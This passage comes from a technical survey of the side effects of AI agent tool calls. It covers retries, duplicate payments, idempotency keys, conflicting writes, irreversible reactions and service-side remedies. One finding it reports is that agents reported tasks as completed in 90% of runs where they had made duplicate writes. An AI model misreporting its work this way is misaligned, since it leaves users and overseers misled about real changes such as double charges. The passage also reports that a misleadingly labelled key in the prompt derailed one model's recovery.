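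In Kubernetes, callers could reach the same deployment through two versions of its interface, `apps/v1` and `extensions/v1beta1`. A webhook whose rule names only the first and requires an exact match misses changes made through the second. The default setting, "Equivalent", catches them because the Kubernetes server can convert between the two versions. A harness outside the service usually can't do this conversion.

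In Gupta and colleagues' tests, models often gave a user's login name where the tool required an internal identifier, which caused 73.5% of the errors in that field. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating agents working at the same time, gives each object a stable identity for the session. Its framework, rather than the agent, builds the final request from the identifiers declared in the call. This prevents an agent from declaring one object and changing another, but the framework would still need information about any object that has two names in the service.

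### What happened and what the caller observed

Trofimov and Novikov's *effect-history model* distinguishes the caller's attempts, the effects in the outside world, and the caller's observations. One operation, such as paying an invoice, can have several attempts. An observation can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown", where "unknown" means only that the observer doesn't know whether the payment happened.

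In their example, a harness pays an invoice, gets no reply and tries again:

| Entry in the history | What happens in the world | What the harness observes |
|---|---|---|
| `attempt(a1, pay_invoice)` | The harness sends the payment request. | No result yet |
| `externalize(a1, e1)` | The payment goes through. | Still no result |
| `observe(a1, unknown)` | Nothing further changes. | The call has timed out. |
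| `attempt(a2, pay_invoice)` | The harness sends the request again. | No result yet |
| `externalize(a2, e2)` | A second payment goes through. | Still no result |

If the first payment had never happened, the harness would have observed exactly the same things before it retried, and the retry would have been correct.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, add a third possibility, in which the first request is still running. Checking with the service may not settle the matter. A reply of "not found" fits all three cases, because a finished payment can take time to appear in the records that the query searches. The harness has to choose its next step without knowing which case it is in:

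| Next step | First payment went through | First payment never ran | First payment is still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again | Two payments | One payment | Two payments |
| Treat the invoice as paid | One payment | No payment | One payment, later |
| Send a refund | A payment and its refund | A refund for nothing | A refund, then the payment |

The may-modify set for the payment is the same in every cell, because it lists the invoice and the accounts involved but not the number of payments. The timeout affects only what the harness can establish about actual changes. In the last column, a snapshot taken right after the timeout would show no payment, but the account would change later.

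### Eight anomalies

From this model, Trofimov and Novikov derive eight patterns in which tool calls leave the world in the wrong state, or risk doing so:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice. | A retry pays an invoice again. |
| Missing effect | A workflow finishes without a change it needed. | An order closes with its invoice unpaid. |
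| Orphaned compensation | The caller reverses a call without knowing whether it took effect. | A refund goes out for a payment that never happened. |
| Uncompensated residue | An abandoned workflow leaves a change behind. | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket. |
| Premature externalization | A change goes out before the workflow's outcome is settled. | A company sends a job offer, then denies approval. |
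| Contaminated speculation | A lasting change depends on one that the caller later withdraws. | Invitations name a room whose booking the agent has cancelled. |
| Conflicting externalization | Two workflows change one resource in no agreed order. | Two coding agents publish incompatible versions of a file. |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction survives the reversal of its cause. | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws. |

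The first three correspond to the three rows of the previous table. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the list is complete, since outside parties can react in unlimited ways. Duplicates, conflicts and phantom compensation matter most for tracking, because in each case the harness's record of its calls can differ from what has actually changed.

### Duplicated effects

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured duplicate writes in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. When a write had succeeded and only its acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74%. The researchers caused these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show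 how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

The paper also proves that checking before a retry can't always work. Suppose an agent is certain to complete a payment within ten minutes if its first request never runs. It must do so by sending a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request does reach the service but takes an hour to run. Every check during the first ten minutes gives the same answer as if the request had never run, so the agent still sends the second one, and the payment is eventually made twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take, and few services publish such a limit.

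An *idempotency key* lets a caller retry a request without repeating its effect. The caller attaches an identifier to the request, and the service acts only once on each identifier. In one experiment, requests in progress took between 40 seconds and two hours to take effect. Waiting up to an hour before checking produced the right number of effects in 84% of runs, which took an average of 50 simulated minutes each. When a harness component automatically attached keys to every write, 94% of runs had the right number of effects, and the average time was 1.5 simulated minutes.

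A key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Liu and colleagues found that a second, invalid key in the prompt could stop GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three models they compared, from recovering with the valid one. The model recovered with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Storing the key in the harness is therefore safer than letting the model choose it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key partly from the time, rounded to an interval. A harness that recomputed such a key after the interval ended would get a different key and lose the protection against duplicates.

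An agent's own report is weak evidence here. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Conflicting writes

Suppose two coding agents start from the same version of a file, and each publishes a different update without seeing the other's. Both calls succeed, but the final contents depend on which update arrives last. A harness that controls both agents can predict the conflict because the file appears in both may-modify sets. It will miss the conflict if the calls use different names for the file, or if one call changes it through a hidden trigger.

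Comparing sets can also produce false alarms. Two calls that each add one to a counter share a resource, but their order doesn't matter, so they *commute*. Because commuting is a property of a pair of operations, Trofimov and Novikov argue that someone must declare it for the resource and not separately for each tool. It differs from idempotence, which means that repeating an operation has no further effect. Adding one commutes with adding one, but it isn't idempotent because each repetition changes the total. Deleting a record is idempotent, but it doesn't commute with editing the record because the result depends on which happens first.

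A harness can't list the writes of agents it doesn't control. If another company's agent can edit the same shared file, only the service that holds the file can put all the writes in order.

### Consequences that outlive a reversal

If the release assistant announces version 2.4 by mistake, it can send a correction, but some subscribers may already have installed the software. Trofimov and Novikov note that whoever reacts doesn't have to be a person. A supplier's purchasing agent could act on a withdrawn offer within seconds. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* similarly counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice for a while.

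Reversals can fail inside a single service too. In Gupta and colleagues' equipment example, taking back the fourth item wouldn't restore the user's clearance, because the rule described there only lowers it. It also wouldn't return the items that the second rule had removed. To undo the call, someone would need a record of every change it caused, but the agent receives only a success message.

The safest time to intervene is therefore before anyone outside can observe the change, which is the purpose of *Cordon*'s outbox.

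### What callers can't guarantee

Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what a harness can guarantee when it can only call a service and read the replies. They derive these informally from their definitions and leave full proofs to later work.

- **An unknown outcome may never be resolved safely.** Over an unreliable network, the harness can't find out within a fixed time whether a call took effect. Retrying risks a duplicate, assuming success risks a missing effect, and sending a refund risks reversing nothing. Abandoning the workflow risks leaving a change behind, and waiting leaves the task unfinished.
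- **The harness can't generally repair conflicting writes that are irreversible.** The usual repair is to undo one write and apply it again in the right order, which requires a way to undo it. Someone has to order the writes beforehand.
- **Reversing an action doesn't reverse other people's reactions.** The harness doesn't control what outsiders did after they saw the original change. It can only prevent them from seeing the change too early.
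- **The harness can't make irreversible changes at two services as a single step.** It may crash after the first change and find that the second is impossible. Both services would have to support a protocol in which each prepares its change and waits for a common signal to commit.

The fourth limit applies to `publish_notes` if the team can't withdraw a published page. The web host and the mail service are separate, so a crash between the two calls can leave the notes published but not announced.

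These limits affect whether the harness can find out what a call changed and correct it afterward. They don't rule out a sound bound on what the call may change.

### What a service could offer

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty, but some remedies help only after the call:

| Remedy | Help before the call | Help after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Status query | None | Shows whether the call took effect |
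| Idempotency key | None | Makes a retry safe |
| Dry run | Previews the changes from the current state | Little |
| Stable resource identifiers | Let the harness match names across calls | Let it trace what depended on a change |
| Declared scope | Bounds what the call may change | Shows where to look for changes |

A status query has to do more than report that it found no payment. Liu and colleagues give this rule for when a retry *a* is justified, given an observation *o* and the service's guarantees *c*:

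AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

*W* is the set of all situations consistent with the evidence. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the first attempt has permanently ended without effect in every situation in *W*. A status query that can't distinguish "never ran" from "still running" doesn't establish the second condition.

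In November 2025, MCP added an experimental feature called tasks, which provides part of such a query. The server returns a handle that the harness can use to check a call's progress. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reply containing the handle can also get lost, which leaves the harness with the same problem for the request that started the task.

Dry runs are more useful for prediction, provided they cover the triggers. Kubernetes requires developers to declare whether each webhook has side effects during a dry run. If a dry run would involve a webhook that hasn't been declared safe, the request fails, so the caller learns that no reliable preview is available. But the declaration is only the developer's claim, and a dry run, like a staged run, covers only one starting state.

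Only a declared scope could set limits on what a tool call may change across every possible execution. Adam and colleagues' prototype can't distinguish reading a post from publishing one on the same domain, so they suggest that web services could supply contracts similar to the paper's synopses.

Each customer of a platform like ServiceNow adds its own rules, so the provider would need a separate contract for each customer. It could compute these contracts because the platform stores the rules as readable records with conditions and actions. A program could start with the fields that a call writes, add the fields written by any rule that those changes might trigger, and repeat until it finds no new fields, as in MOD analysis. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues note that some results also depend on the order in which the platform runs the rules, which can't be fully determined from the rules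 themselves. That makes it harder to predict a field's final value, but a bound can allow for every order. If a rule called another company's service, the calculation would have to stop there and either assume the worst or use that company's declared scope.

A declared scope also has to be updated as the service changes, because a provider can add a new recipient or an external action without changing the tool's interface. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests comparing code changes, developers' specifications and observed network traffic between versions to detect such changes. Until the tracker's provider confirms which edits send mail, the release team might use Trofimov and Novikov's labels to record `ticket:{id}` as an established effect of `update_ticket` and `message:*` as an unknown one.
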